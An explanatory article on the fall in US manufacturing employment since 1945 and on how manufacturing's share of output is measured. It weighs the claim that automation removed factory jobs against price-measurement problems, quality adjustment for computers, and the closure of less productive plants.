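# Falling manufacturing employment and manufacturing's share of output in the United States since 1945

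## Factory jobs and factory output, 1945 to 2026

Manufacturing is the part of an economy that turns materials and parts into goods, from steel and bread to medicines and microchips. In the United States it employed nearly a third of workers outside farming in 1950 and about 8 per cent in November 2026. Over the same period American factories greatly increased the quantity of goods they made, and for decades that quantity grew about as fast as the whole economy.

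Many economists have linked the two trends through automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before, but economists dispute most steps of the argument. If manufacturing kept its share of national output while its share of the workforce kept falling, each factory worker must have produced more, and automation seems to be the obvious reason. People now use the same reasoning to predict how the next generation of machines will affect factory work.

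### The number of factory jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) monthly series on manufacturing employment starts in January 1939, at 9.1 million jobs. War production nearly doubled that number, to 16.6 million in November 1943. Demobilisation then eliminated 1.7 million factory jobs between August and September 1945 alone. The count fell to 11.9 million in February 1946 and recovered to 14.1 million by that September. A comparison that starts in 1945 therefore depends a good deal on the month, because there were 15.7 million factory jobs in January and 12.5 million in December.

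The number of factory jobs rose unevenly over the next three decades. Factories laid people off in each recession and hired again in each recovery, and they added 4 million jobs between February 1961 and August 1969. Factory employment reached its all-time peak of 19.55 million in June 1979.

From there to 2000, factory employment fell by just 12 per cent, as *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018) points out. Most of that fall came in the recessions of the early 1980s, when employment dropped to 16.7 million. It climbed back to 18 million by the middle of 1984 and then stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 million for the rest of the century.

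Factory employment fell by about a third after 2000, from 17.3 million workers in the middle of that year to 11.45 million in February 2010, a loss of 5.9 million jobs. More than half of the loss came before the spring of 2004, years before the financial crisis, and the recovery from the 2001 recession brought back almost none of those jobs. Factories lost another 2.3 million jobs in the recession that began at the end of 2007. The losses were not limited to old industries such as textiles. *What happened to U.S. manufacturing?* (Handley 2024) finds that makers of computers and electronics and makers of vehicles and other transport equipment each lost more than 700,000 jobs over the decade.

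Factories have since regained about a fifth of the jobs they lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts factory employment at 12.68 million in October 2026, up from a low of 12.58 million in December 2025. *November Jobs Report* (Smith, 2026) reports a further gain of 13,000 in November, bringing the total to about 12.7 million.

BLS will probably revise that level slightly. The monthly figures come from a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies, and once a year BLS corrects them against unemployment-insurance filings, which cover nearly all workers. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports that the preliminary correction for the year to March 2026 lowers the manufacturing count.

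### The share of all jobs

The employment share, which is manufacturing jobs as a percentage of all nonfarm jobs, has a quite different history from the number of manufacturing jobs. Outside the war years, it peaked at 32 per cent in May 1953, according to BLS. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Is U.S. Manufacturing Disappearing?* (2010) puts the share at nearly 31 per cent in 1950. It had fallen to 20.7 per cent by 1980 and 13.1 per cent by 2000, and was 9.1 per cent in 2009. In November 2026 it was 8.0 per cent, or 12.7 million of roughly 159.2 million jobs. That total takes into account the 78,000 jobs that BLS cut from its earlier estimates for September and October, as reported in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

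Between 1950 and 1980, factories added about 4.7 million jobs, but their share of all jobs fell by ten percentage points because other employers hired faster. By 2006, factories had about as many workers as in 1950, just over 14 million, but their share had more than halved.

At their peak in June 1979, factories had 19.6 million of the country's 90.1 million nonfarm jobs, or 21.7 per cent. In June 2019 they had 12.8 million of 150.8 million, or 8.5 per cent. If factory employment had stayed at 19.6 million and every other industry had hired exactly as it did, factories would have had 12.4 per cent of 157.5 million jobs. Growth elsewhere would therefore have produced about nine of the thirteen points of decline even without any loss of factory jobs; education and health services alone added 17.4 million jobs. This rough calculation is artificial, since some of the people who left factories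 filled those other jobs, but it shows that a good explanation of the falling share may explain rather little of the fall in the number of factory jobs. The share fell by roughly three to five points in every decade from 1950 to 2010, while the number fell mainly in two bursts, one after 1979 and a much larger one after 2000.

### What factories produce

Output is harder to measure than employment. If a workshop buys timber, screws and electricity for $60 and sells the finished table for $100, its gross output is $100, the full value of what it produces. Its value added is $40, the amount left after subtracting what it bought. Economists usually prefer value added when they compare an industry with the whole economy, because the sawmill's output already includes the timber, and adding up gross output would count it twice. The value added of all industries together equals gross domestic product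 (GDP).

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP, defines value added in the notes to *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) as the sum of employees' pay, taxes on production minus subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is roughly profit before deducting wear on equipment. The BEA's accounts of value added by industry begin in 1947, and *Toward a BEA-BLS Integrated Industry-level Production Account for 1947-2016* (2020) treats that year as the start of the whole series. The official output figures therefore do not cover the upheaval of 1945 and 1946 that is visible in the job counts.

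Manufacturing's share of output also depends on whether it is measured in nominal or real terms. Nominal output values goods at the prices of the year they were made. Real, or inflation-adjusted, output uses a price index called a deflator to remove the effect of price changes. For example, an economy that makes only tables and haircuts might sell 1,000 tables at $100 and 10,000 haircuts at $10 in one year, so that each accounts for half of its output. A generation later it sells 50 per cent more of both, 1,500 tables and 15,000 haircuts, but tables now cost $80 and haircuts $20. The nominal share of tables has fallen from 50 per cent to 29 per cent ($120,000 out of $420,000), while their real share, measured at the old prices, is still 50 per cent.

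Manufacturing's share of nominal GDP in the United States fell by a third between 1947 and 1987, from 25.6 per cent to 17.1 per cent, mainly because manufacturing prices rose more slowly than prices across the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2005) found that real value added in manufacturing grew by 3.5 per cent a year over the period, almost as fast as real GDP, which grew by 3.6 per cent. Prices rose by 3.0 per cent a year for manufacturing and by 4.0 per cent for GDP. Over forty years, these two differences compound to a loss of about a third of the nominal share.

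The table below compares manufacturing jobs and output. The job counts are annual averages of the BLS series, with those for 1970 to 2009 taken from the Economic Policy Institute's *Total U.S. manufacturing employment, 1970–2013*. The employment shares up to 2009 come from the Chicago Fed. The nominal output shares come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), except those for 1950 and 2007, which come from the Chicago Fed. The latest output share is from BEA's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). The growth rates up to 1987 are for real value added. Those after 1987 are for real gross output, from Gordon and Ryu's *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (2026), and are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones.

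| Year | Factory jobs (millions) | Employment share | Nominal share of GDP | Growth of real manufacturing output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.0 | 31% | 27% | 4.1% (1947–57) |
| 1960 | 15.4 | 28.4% | 26.9% (1957) | 4.5% (1957–67) |
| 1970 | 17.8 | 25.1% | 25.2% (1967) | 2.9% (1967–77) |
| 1980 | 18.7 | 20.7% | 21.6% (1977) | 2.7% (1977–87) |
| 1990 | 17.7 | 16.2% | 17.1% (1987) | 3.3% (1987–2000) |
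| 2000 | 17.3 | 13.1% | – | about 0 (2000–23) |
| 2009 | 11.8 | 9.1% | 12.1% (2007) | – |
| Nov. 2026 | 12.7 | 8.0% | 10.2% (early 2021) | – |

Manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall more than a decade before its share of nominal GDP, which was fairly stable until 1967. After 2000, the number of manufacturing jobs fell sharply and output stopped growing.

### From output and jobs to automation

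Labour productivity is real output per hour worked or per worker. It connects output with employment, and a little algebra gives the link. Divide manufacturing's output per worker by output per worker in the whole economy, and rearrange:

(manufacturing output ÷ manufacturing jobs) ÷ (GDP ÷ all jobs) = real share of output ÷ employment share

If manufacturing's share of real output stays constant while its share of employment falls from 31 to 8 per cent, the ratio of output per worker in manufacturing to output per worker in the whole economy must rise to 3.9 times its starting value. Over the 76 years from 1950 to 2026, that means output per worker growing about 1.8 percentage points a year faster in manufacturing than in the whole economy.

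The Chicago Fed makes the case in almost these terms. Its article sets a 600 per cent rise in manufacturing output between 1950 and 2007 against a 560 per cent rise in real GDP, finds productivity growth of 2.9 per cent a year in manufacturing, and concludes that work which took 1,000 people in 1950 took 184 in 2009. It credits more and better machinery, along with improved production processes and inventory management. The FRED Blog's *Manufacturing employment and productivity*, from the St. Louis Fed, is a shorter and more recent version, which calls the trends since 1987 consistent with automation. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, attributes the view to many economists and then argues against it. Written out in full, with its forecast attached, the argument has six premises:

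1. Manufacturing's share of inflation-adjusted output held steady.
2. Its share of employment fell.
3. So its productivity grew faster than the rest of the economy's.
4. That productivity growth reflects automation.
5. So automation removed the jobs.
6. So new automation will do the same.

Only the fall in the employment share is beyond serious dispute.

BEA's figures up to 1987 give good support for a steady output share, but the support looks much weaker for the years since 2000. Gordon and Ryu calculate that real gross output in manufacturing was the same in 2023 as in 2000, while real GDP was 57 per cent higher. Gross output and value added can diverge, however, and the St. Louis Fed's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) shows that real value added in manufacturing was 1.8 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. Economists also disagree about how to interpret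 a real share, because it depends heavily on how prices are measured.

Houseman questions whether productivity really grew faster in factories, arguing that since the 1980s one fairly small industry, computers and electronics, has driven the apparently robust growth, and that its extraordinary figures reflect how statisticians account for better products. Some of the Chicago Fed's own figures also fail to show faster growth in factories. They put productivity growth from 1950 to 1979 at 2.5 per cent a year in both manufacturing and the nonfarm economy, although manufacturing's employment share fell by some ten points in those decades. Differences in measurement may partly explain this, since the employment share counts workers while official productivity statistics usually count hours, and "the nonfarm economy" is narrower than GDP. The recent figures do not have this ambiguity. *US Manufacturing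 Employment Growing Faster Than Output*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, finds that factory jobs grew by 9.4 per cent between 2010 and 2025 while real output grew by only 5.1 per cent. Output per factory worker therefore fell, while productivity in the nonfarm business sector rose by nearly 25 per cent.

Even where productivity did rise, automation need not be the reason. Suppose an industry has two plants, each making 100 chairs a day, one with 10 workers and the other with 20. Average output is 6.7 chairs per worker. If cheap imports close the second plant, the average rises to 10 without any new machines. Gordon and Ryu think such closures partly explain why measured productivity kept growing between 2000 and 2010. But research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Handley, supports the automation account. They found larger employment declines after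 1990 in the industries most suited to robots.

Rising productivity reduces factory jobs only if sales grow more slowly than productivity. A factory that doubles both its output per hour and its sales needs as many hours of work as before. More generally, hours grow at approximately the rate of output growth minus the rate of productivity growth. Using price indexes that they consider more accurate than the official ones, Gordon and Ryu estimate that manufacturing productivity grew by 4.7 per cent a year from 1987 to 2000 and 5.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010. Although these rates are nearly the same, employment was stable in the first period and shrank by 4.0 per cent a year in the second, because output growth fell from 4.7 per cent to 1.0 per cent a year. On these numbers, faster productivity growth cannot explain the difference in employment between the two periods.

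A defender of the productivity argument can reply that this leaves open why output slowed. Perhaps people want only so many goods, however cheap they become, in which case steady productivity growth must eventually cut jobs. The Chicago Fed says something similar in a footnote, that demand at home and abroad did not respond strongly enough to offset falling prices. Gordon and Ryu blame imports instead. The FRED Blog notes that since about 2010 manufacturing productivity has been nearly flat and manufacturing's share of employment has fallen much more slowly, which supports the productivity argument or is at least consistent with it. Handley doubts that any single explanation is enough, because trade, technology and industrial structure affect one another and their separate effects are hard to isolate.

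The forecast has every weakness of the steps before it and also assumes that new machines will affect employment as the old ones did. One current example is machine vision, the use of cameras and software to inspect, measure, identify or locate objects in production. A manufacturer might use it to replace an inspector. It might also use it to catch defects that no inspector would have seen, which may reduce waste and win orders without removing anyone's task.

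## What a stable share of real GDP means

The best-known statement of the premise that manufacturing kept its share of real output is in a 2014 journal article by Martin Neil Baily and Barry Bosworth, economists at the Brookings Institution. One of their charts shows manufacturing's share of jobs falling steadily from 1960 onwards while its share of real GDP barely changes. In a 2018 Bloomberg View column, *Shares of Real GDP Don't Give the Real Story of Manufacturing*, Justin Fox reproduces the chart and states the conclusion most readers would draw from it, that manufacturing had shed jobs without losing any of its importance to the economy.

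In a 2017 paper, YiLi Chien and Paul Morris of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis extended the claim back to the 1940s. They put manufacturing's share of real GDP between 11.3 and 13.6 per cent over the whole period and called it "fairly constant", although the top of that range is a fifth higher than the bottom. AMT, a trade association whose members build metalworking machinery, quotes the result in *Unearthing a New Golden Age of US Manufacturing* (2025) while arguing that American factories are doing better than their job numbers suggest.

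### The falling nominal share

Measured in each year's prices, manufacturing's share of GDP fell from 26.9 per cent in 1957 to 10.2 per cent in early 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The share had been fairly level until 1967 because makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery gained three points between 1947 and 1957, while makers of nondurables such as food and clothing lost nearly three by 1967. After that both groups declined, most sharply in 1967–72 and 1977–82, periods that included recessions.

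Chien and Morris attribute the gap between manufacturing's nominal and real shares of GDP to the slower rise in manufacturing prices, which also accounts for most of the fall in the nominal share up to 1987. The falling nominal share and the flat real share are therefore compatible, and economists who cite one against the other are usually disagreeing about which matters.

The choice between nominal and real output shares matters a good deal for the automation argument. Manufacturing had 31 per cent of jobs and 27 per cent of nominal GDP in 1950. Around the start of 2020 it had about 8.5 per cent of jobs and 10.2 per cent of nominal GDP. In current dollars, value added per factory worker therefore rose by roughly 40 per cent relative to value added per worker in the whole economy. If manufacturing's share of real GDP was constant, the same fall in its employment share implies that this ratio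 rose to more than three and a half times its 1950 level. Nearly all of the exceptional productivity growth that the argument is meant to explain thus appears only after adjusting for prices. That growth may still be real, since falling relative prices may themselves reflect faster productivity growth, but its measured size depends heavily on how the adjustment is made.

### Fixed prices and the choice of base year

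Until 1996 the BEA measured real GDP at fixed prices. It chose a base year and added up the quantities produced in each year, valued at base-year prices. Real GDP for 1990 in 1982 prices is what the output of 1990 would have cost if no price had changed since 1982.

Suppose that people in a small economy spend $30 on manufactures and $70 on services, both of which cost $1 a unit. A few decades later they buy twice as much of both, 60 units of manufactures and 140 of services. Manufactures still cost $1 a unit, but services now cost $4. People therefore spend $60 on manufactures and $560 on services, or $620 in total.

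| Manufacturing's share | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 30% (30 of 100) | 9.7% (60 of 620) |
| Real, in first-year prices | 30% (30 of 100) | 30% (60 of 200) |
| Real, in last-year prices | 9.7% (30 of 310) | 9.7% (60 of 620) |

Both versions of the real share are constant, one at 30 per cent and the other at 9.7 per cent, because the two quantities grew at the same rate. The levels differ only because the statistician used different prices, so one cannot tell from a constant real share whether manufacturing is a third or a tenth of the economy.

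Fixed prices also distort growth rates when quantities grow at different rates. People tend to buy much more of whatever becomes cheap, and an early base year values those extra purchases at the old high price. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) calculates American GDP growth in 1998 with several base years. (NIPA stands for the National Income and Product Accounts, the BEA tables that contain GDP.) Growth was 4.5 per cent in 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent in 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent in 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent in 1970 prices. Computers caused most of the difference, because a 1998 machine would have been extremely valuable at 1970 prices.

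Manufacturing's measured growth depends on the method used to adjust for price changes. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a 2002 San Francisco Fed letter by the economist Charles Jones, reports that manufacturing output grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1977 and 1987 when valued in fixed 1987 prices, but by 2.7 per cent under the method that BEA adopted in 1996. Real GDP grew by 3.1 per cent a year over that decade, so manufacturing fell well behind on the old figures and only slightly behind on the new ones.

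### Chained dollars

The method of 1996 never compares distant years directly. BEA takes two neighbouring years, say 1997 and 1998, and calculates the growth of output between them twice, once in 1997 prices and once in 1998 prices. It then takes the geometric mean of the two results, a formula that the American economist Irving Fisher popularised in the 1920s:

growth from 1997 to 1998 = √(growth in 1997 prices × growth in 1998 prices)

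Growth here is a multiple, so 4 per cent growth is 1.04. BEA repeats the calculation for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results together to form a chain, called a quantity index. To convert the index into real GDP in "chained 2017 dollars", it sets real GDP equal to nominal GDP in 2017, the current base year, and scales every other year by the index. A different base year would change all the dollar levels by the same proportion without changing any growth rate, which was the purpose of the reform.

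The drawback is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. Jones explains this with an economy of computers and oranges, and this example adapts his with rounder numbers. People spend $50 on manufactures and $50 on services, both at $1 a unit. Later, the price of manufactures falls to 25 cents a unit, and people buy 200 units instead of 50. They still buy 50 units of services at $1, so they still spend $50 on each.

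Output has grown from 100 to 250 in first-year prices, a multiple of 2.5, and from 62.5 to 100 in last-year prices, a multiple of 1.6. The product of the two multiples is 4, and its square root is 2, so chained real GDP has doubled.

| In chained first-year dollars | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactures | 50 | 200 |
| Services | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the two | 100 | 250 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 200 |
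| Manufactures ÷ real GDP | 50% | 100% |
| Services ÷ real GDP | 50% | 25% |

Manufactures appear to make up 100 per cent of real GDP, and services another 25 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the row for manufactures counts each of the 200 units at its first-year price of $1, while the growth of real GDP gives less weight to the later units, which had become cheap. If the last year is the base, the problem appears in the first year instead, when manufactures come to 25 per cent of real GDP and services to 100 per cent. Jones remarks that if semiconductors kept improving fast enough, the ratio of real equipment and software investment to real GDP might one day exceed one.

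The official figures have the same defect in a milder form. Whelan added up the 24 categories of equipment investment in 1992 dollars and got a sum 15 per cent larger than the official total for 1998 and 46 per cent larger for 1960. In his account, the discrepancy is zero in the base year, tends to grow with distance from that year in either direction, and is largest where relative prices have changed most.

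A short formula describes what a "share of real GDP" measures when both series are in chained dollars:

real share in any year = nominal share in the base year × (manufacturing's growth since the base year ÷ GDP's growth since the base year)

In the example, manufactured goods made up half of spending in the base year. Their quantity then quadrupled while GDP doubled, so the formula gives 50 per cent × 4 ÷ 2, or 100 per cent. For earlier years, the same calculation works backwards from the base year.

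The formula also explains the level of the St. Louis figures. In 2017 BEA was using 2009 as its base year, and manufacturing's nominal share in the years around 2009 was about 12 per cent. Chien and Morris's range of 11.3 to 13.6 per cent is that 12 per cent, carried back to the 1940s and adjusted for small differences in growth. Manufacturing was actually about a quarter of the economy in the 1940s. If BEA had chosen 1947 as its base year, the same calculation would have produced a fairly constant share of about a quarter up to the present.

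AMT updates the ratio and finds that it has been around 10 per cent since early 2023, slightly below Chien and Morris's figures. The latest data give a similar share, 10.1 per cent, for the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed reports real value added in manufacturing of $2,470.6 billion, and Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a data vendor's copy of the BEA series, lists real GDP of $24,408.0 billion. Both figures are in chained 2017 dollars. Because manufacturing's nominal share was lower in 2017 than in 2009, part of the decline that AMT reports probably comes from the change of base year from 2009 to 2017.

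### The dispute over real shares

Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote his paper because he kept finding such ratios in academic journals and in the work of business economists. His main example was information-processing equipment. The ratio of real investment in it to all real equipment investment rose from 7 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 1998, but its share in actual dollars rose only from 22 to 34 per cent. Firms in 1970 were already spending heavily on computing, but at the prices of the time they got very little of it.

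Measuring real output in fixed prices would make the components sum to the total again, but each component's share would still depend on which year's prices were used. Whelan calculated that information-processing equipment made up 48 per cent of equipment investment in 1998 when valued in 1992 prices, and 85 per cent in 1960 prices. He thought neither number meant much, and recommended nominal shares for questions about where an economy's resources go.

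BEA similarly warns users to be careful in comparing chained-dollar series and usually prefers comparisons in current dollars. BEA's *Did You Know?* (2004) accepts chained-dollar levels for calculating growth rates but not as a guide to a component's "relative importance". The BEA economists Moyer, Reinsdorf and Yuskavage treat nominal value added as the measure of an industry's size relative to GDP and real value added as the measure of its contribution to growth.

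An industry's contribution to GDP growth is approximately its nominal share of GDP multiplied by its own real growth rate. When manufacturing was 26.9 per cent of GDP, as in 1957, 4 per cent growth in its output added about 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth. At 10.2 per cent of GDP, the same 4 per cent adds 0.4 points. So even if manufacturing output had grown as fast as GDP every year, its contribution would have shrunk by more than half, a decline that the flat line on the chart does not show.

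In 2018 Fox sent Whelan, by then a professor in Dublin, the Baily and Bosworth chart and the one from the St. Louis Fed. Whelan replied that both papers "report mistaken calculations". Fox then wrote to the authors. Baily, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, answered that the basic story was right: the nominal share had fallen steadily, but the real share had not fallen in the same way because manufactured goods had become relatively cheap. He conceded that "saying the real share is constant may be an overstatement". He also agreed that the calculation becomes less accurate further from the base year, and doubted there was a good remedy. According to Bloomberg View, Baily and Bosworth had known that the real share was a problematic measure but still thought it better than the nominal share. By the end, Fox was certain that the real share was not the better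 measure.

Fox was right about the level of the real share, but his description of the percentages as "effectively nonsense" goes too far if it includes their movement over time. By the formula above, the ratio is a constant multiplied by manufacturing's growth relative to GDP's. Changing the base year moves the whole line up or down by the same proportion, so it cannot make a flat line slope. Whelan rejected calling such a ratio a share, but he allowed that it can illustrate how the numerator has grown relative to the denominator.

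The economist Menzie Chinn proposed a fairly simple remedy in *Assessing Trends in Real Shares*, an Econbrowser reply to Fox's column. His method subtracts the logarithm of real GDP from the logarithm of real manufacturing value added and sets the difference to zero in a starting year. A result above zero means manufacturing has grown more than GDP since then, and a result below zero means it has grown less. Because the result is not a percentage, readers are unlikely to mistake it for a share of GDP. Chinn also added up manufacturing's contributions to growth since 1960 and found that they were smaller than its 1960 weight in the economy would have implied.

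Two months after the column's correction, the St. Louis Fed's *Is US Manufacturing Fundamentally Strong?* again reported that manufacturing's share of GDP had been roughly constant over time.

The premise is defensible if it is stated without the word "share", as the claim that the quantity of value added in manufacturing, as BEA measures it, has grown about as fast as real GDP. This is enough for the automation argument, because the conclusion that productivity grew faster in factories than elsewhere depends on how much manufacturing output grew relative to GDP, not on the level of the real share. Whelan's objection therefore refutes the idea that manufacturing is as important to the economy as it used to be, but it does not refute the productivity argument, provided that the growth rates really were similar.

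### Growth rates by period

Real manufacturing output and real GDP grew at similar rates for most of the twentieth century. The table shows average annual growth, using BEA's industry accounts for the years up to 2000. The last row combines BEA's quantity index for manufacturing with Gordon and Ryu's figure for GDP growth.

| Period | Real value added in manufacturing | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–57 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
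| 1957–67 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 1967–77 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 1977–87 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1987–2000 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 2000–23 | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Manufacturing output grew slightly faster than GDP in the first two decades, slightly more slowly in the next two, and faster again in the 1990s, when computers and electronics supplied much of the growth. The Chicago Fed's comparison for 1950 to 2007 implies a difference of about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is small enough to call manufacturing's share of real GDP stable over half a century.

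Manufacturing output stopped keeping pace with real GDP after 2007, later than the collapse in factory jobs might suggest. In FRED's *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*, a BEA series in the St. Louis Fed's public database, manufacturing rises from 77.8 in 2000 to 97.9 in 2007, with 2017 as 100. It grew 3.3 per cent a year, about the same as real GDP's average growth since 1950, while factories lost about three million jobs. The index then fell 11 per cent in two years and did not pass its 2007 level until 2017. By 2023 it had reached 108.6.

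Between 2000 and 2023, real value added in manufacturing rose by 40 per cent and real GDP by 57 per cent. Even if GDP had grown as fast as manufacturing up to 2007, it would have had to grow by 25 per cent between 2007 and 2023 to reach that total, while manufacturing grew by 11 per cent. Chinn's measure gives a compatible date for when manufacturing fell behind. In data that ran to about 2018, manufacturing's cumulative growth from 1960 had been below GDP's since 2014.

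The gap has stopped widening in the past three years. The quarterly version of FRED's *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP* was 116.1 in the first quarter of 2026, 6.8 per cent above its 2023 average. Real GDP grew by 7.1 per cent over the same period, based on the 2023 level in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* and the early 2026 level from Equibles. AMT is right that manufacturing and real GDP have recently grown in step, but manufacturing has not closed any of the gap that opened after 2007.

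This weakens the argument about automation for the period since 2000 but does not refute it. Manufacturing's share of jobs fell from 13.1 per cent in 2000 to 8.0 per cent in 2026. If manufacturing output had kept pace with GDP, output per factory worker would have risen by 64 per cent relative to output per worker in the whole economy. With the growth that BEA recorded, the relative rise is about 45 per cent. The rise was also uneven. The St. Louis Fed calculates that between late 2007 and late 2017 output per worker grew by 0.6 per cent a year in manufacturing and by 0.9 per cent in the economy as a whole, so the premise that productivity grows faster in factories was false for that decade.

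These figures also depend on using value added. Gordon and Ryu use real gross output, which did not grow between 2000 and 2023. Both results can be correct. If factories produce $300 worth of goods from $200 worth of purchased inputs, their value added is $100. If they later produce the same $300 worth from $160 worth of inputs, all in constant prices, value added is $140, a rise of 40 per cent with no increase in the goods produced. Real savings on materials and parts would produce this pattern, but so would a mistake in measuring the prices of those inputs. Gross output is not strictly comparable with GDP, but if Gordon and Ryu's figure is used in the same calculation, the 45 per cent advantage of factory workers almost disappears.

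## Productivity statistics and the computer industry

Since about 1980, much of manufacturing's lead in productivity growth has come from one industry, computer and electronic products, which makes computers, semiconductors and communications equipment. Whether that lead supports the argument that automation reduced manufacturing employment depends on what statisticians count as an increase in the industry's output.

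### How a faster chip becomes more output

A price index compares the price of the same product at two dates, which is difficult when the product keeps improving. If this year's computer costs as much as last year's but runs faster, buyers get more for their money, and statisticians record a fall in price. In Houseman's example, buyers would pay 15 per cent more for a new model than for the old one, so statisticians count 100 of the new computers as 115 of the old when they measure output.

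Suppose a factory with 50 workers makes 1,000 computers a year and sells them for $1,000 each. The next year, the factory has the same workers make 1,000 computers of a better model and sells them at the same price.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Quality-adjusted price index | 100 | 87 |
| Real output (first-year prices) | $1,000,000 | $1,150,000 |
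| Real output per worker | $20,000 | $23,000 |

Labour productivity has risen by 15 per cent, although the factory has the same workers and makes the same number of computers. The whole gain comes from the design of the product. Even if the factory had made only 900 of the new computers, its real output would have risen by 3.5 per cent.

Statisticians often value such improvements with a hedonic method, a regression that relates the prices of many models to characteristics such as speed and memory. If models with twice the memory typically sell for 10 per cent more, then doubling the memory at an unchanged price counts as a price cut of about 9 per cent. BEA began applying hedonic methods to computers in the mid-1980s. The adjustments compound over time, and by 2016 the real output of the American computer industry was nearly 200 times its 1977 level. The number of machines made in American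 factories did not rise 200-fold, and Houseman thinks it may have fallen.

### Manufacturing without computers

Houseman recalculated the growth of real value added after removing the computer industry from both manufacturing and the private sector. The table gives manufacturing's growth rate as a percentage of the private sector's.

| Period | As published | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–79 | 99% | 94% |
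| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–16 | 63% | 12% |

Computers made little difference to the growth of manufacturing output before 1979. After that, excluding the computer industry cuts the growth rate by more than half, even though the industry never supplied as much as 15 per cent of manufacturing's value added. Between 1977 and 2016, real output excluding computers rose by 45 per cent in manufacturing and by 169 per cent in the private sector, so manufacturing's output fell by nearly half relative to the private sector's. Output in most of manufacturing therefore kept pace with the economy only until about 1980.

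The effect on productivity is smaller. Houseman divides the gap between job growth in manufacturing and in the private sector into a part that matches slower output growth and a part that matches faster growth in output per worker. Multiplying the second part by the size of the gap gives manufacturing's lead in productivity growth, in percentage points a year:

| Period | As published | Without computers |
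|---|---|---|
| 1979–89 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1989–2000 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2000–07 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 2007–16 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1977–2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Manufacturing's published lead in productivity growth for 1977–2016 is slightly above the long-run lead of 1.8 points a year that the automation argument implies, but it is only about half as large without the computer industry. Baily and Bosworth, using an earlier version of the BEA data for 1987–2011, found no lead without computers. Houseman attributes part of the difference between the two results to later revisions of the data.

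Houseman's own figures for 2000 to 2007, when factories lost 3.4 million jobs, fit her argument poorly. With the computer industry excluded, productivity still grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster in manufacturing than in the private sector, which in her accounting matches about three quarters of the gap in job growth. Factories therefore did have faster productivity growth in the years when their jobs disappeared fastest, with or without computers. Houseman responds that this kind of accounting cannot show why productivity rose.

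Houseman argues that the computer industry's measured productivity gains came mostly from research and development that improved its products, not from automation. Factories had automated the production of computers and semiconductors many years earlier. In the statistics, a computer made in 2010 counts as several made in 2000, but that does not mean fewer people were needed to build it. The industry did lose many jobs, which Houseman attributes to offshoring and foreign competition as production moved to Asia.

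In her earlier summary for the Upjohn Institute's *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?*, however, Houseman attributed the job losses since the 1990s to weak output growth "coupled with automation".

### Better products as real output

Houseman accepts that quality gains are real output and thinks the statistical agencies are right to adjust for them. Someone who buys a computer twice as powerful gets twice the computing, and GDP would understate the growth of living standards if it ignored this.

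But the automation argument is about the number of people needed in factories, and in the example above, 50 workers made 1,000 computers both before and after the improvement. A better product can still reduce factory employment, for instance if an office replaces two old servers with one new one. Whether this happens depends on how much computing customers want, and it does not require a machine to take over any factory worker's task.

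A stronger objection is that other manufacturing industries also became more productive. Even without computers, manufacturing keeps a lead in productivity growth of about one percentage point a year. Using corrected price indexes, Gordon and Ryu find that output per hour in the other 18 manufacturing industries grew by 3.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2005. Automation could account for some of that growth.

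Some of the measured productivity growth also reflects product improvement. BLS has adjusted car prices for quality since the 1960s, using manufacturers' estimates of what each improvement cost. By Houseman's figures, the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, while real value added in the motor vehicle industry rose by about 3.5 per cent a year. She attributes the difference to quality adjustment and offshoring, although she accepts that automation may well have removed some jobs in car plants.

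### Higher productivity without new machines

Clothing manufacturing may be an example of productivity rising because weak plants closed. Its output per hour grew by 5.1 per cent a year between 1987 and 2005, faster than in many industries with far more advanced technology. Productivity rose because hours fell by 6.9 per cent a year while output fell by 1.8 per cent a year.

Lashkari and Pearce's *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* ranks textile mills among the four manufacturing industries where labour productivity grew fastest between 1987 and 2007, along with computers, electrical equipment and transport equipment. Yet Gordon and Ryu calculate that textile output fell by half between 2000 and 2010. Better machinery may have contributed to the productivity growth, but the industry probably also closed its least productive mills as output fell, which would have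 raised the average for those that remained.

How much of the growth came from closures is uncertain. Gordon and Ryu think the share may be more than half for 2000–10, but they have only industry totals, which cannot separate closures from improvements inside surviving plants. They rely instead on studies of individual plants and firms, which found that import competition shut inefficient factories and moved production towards more productive ones.

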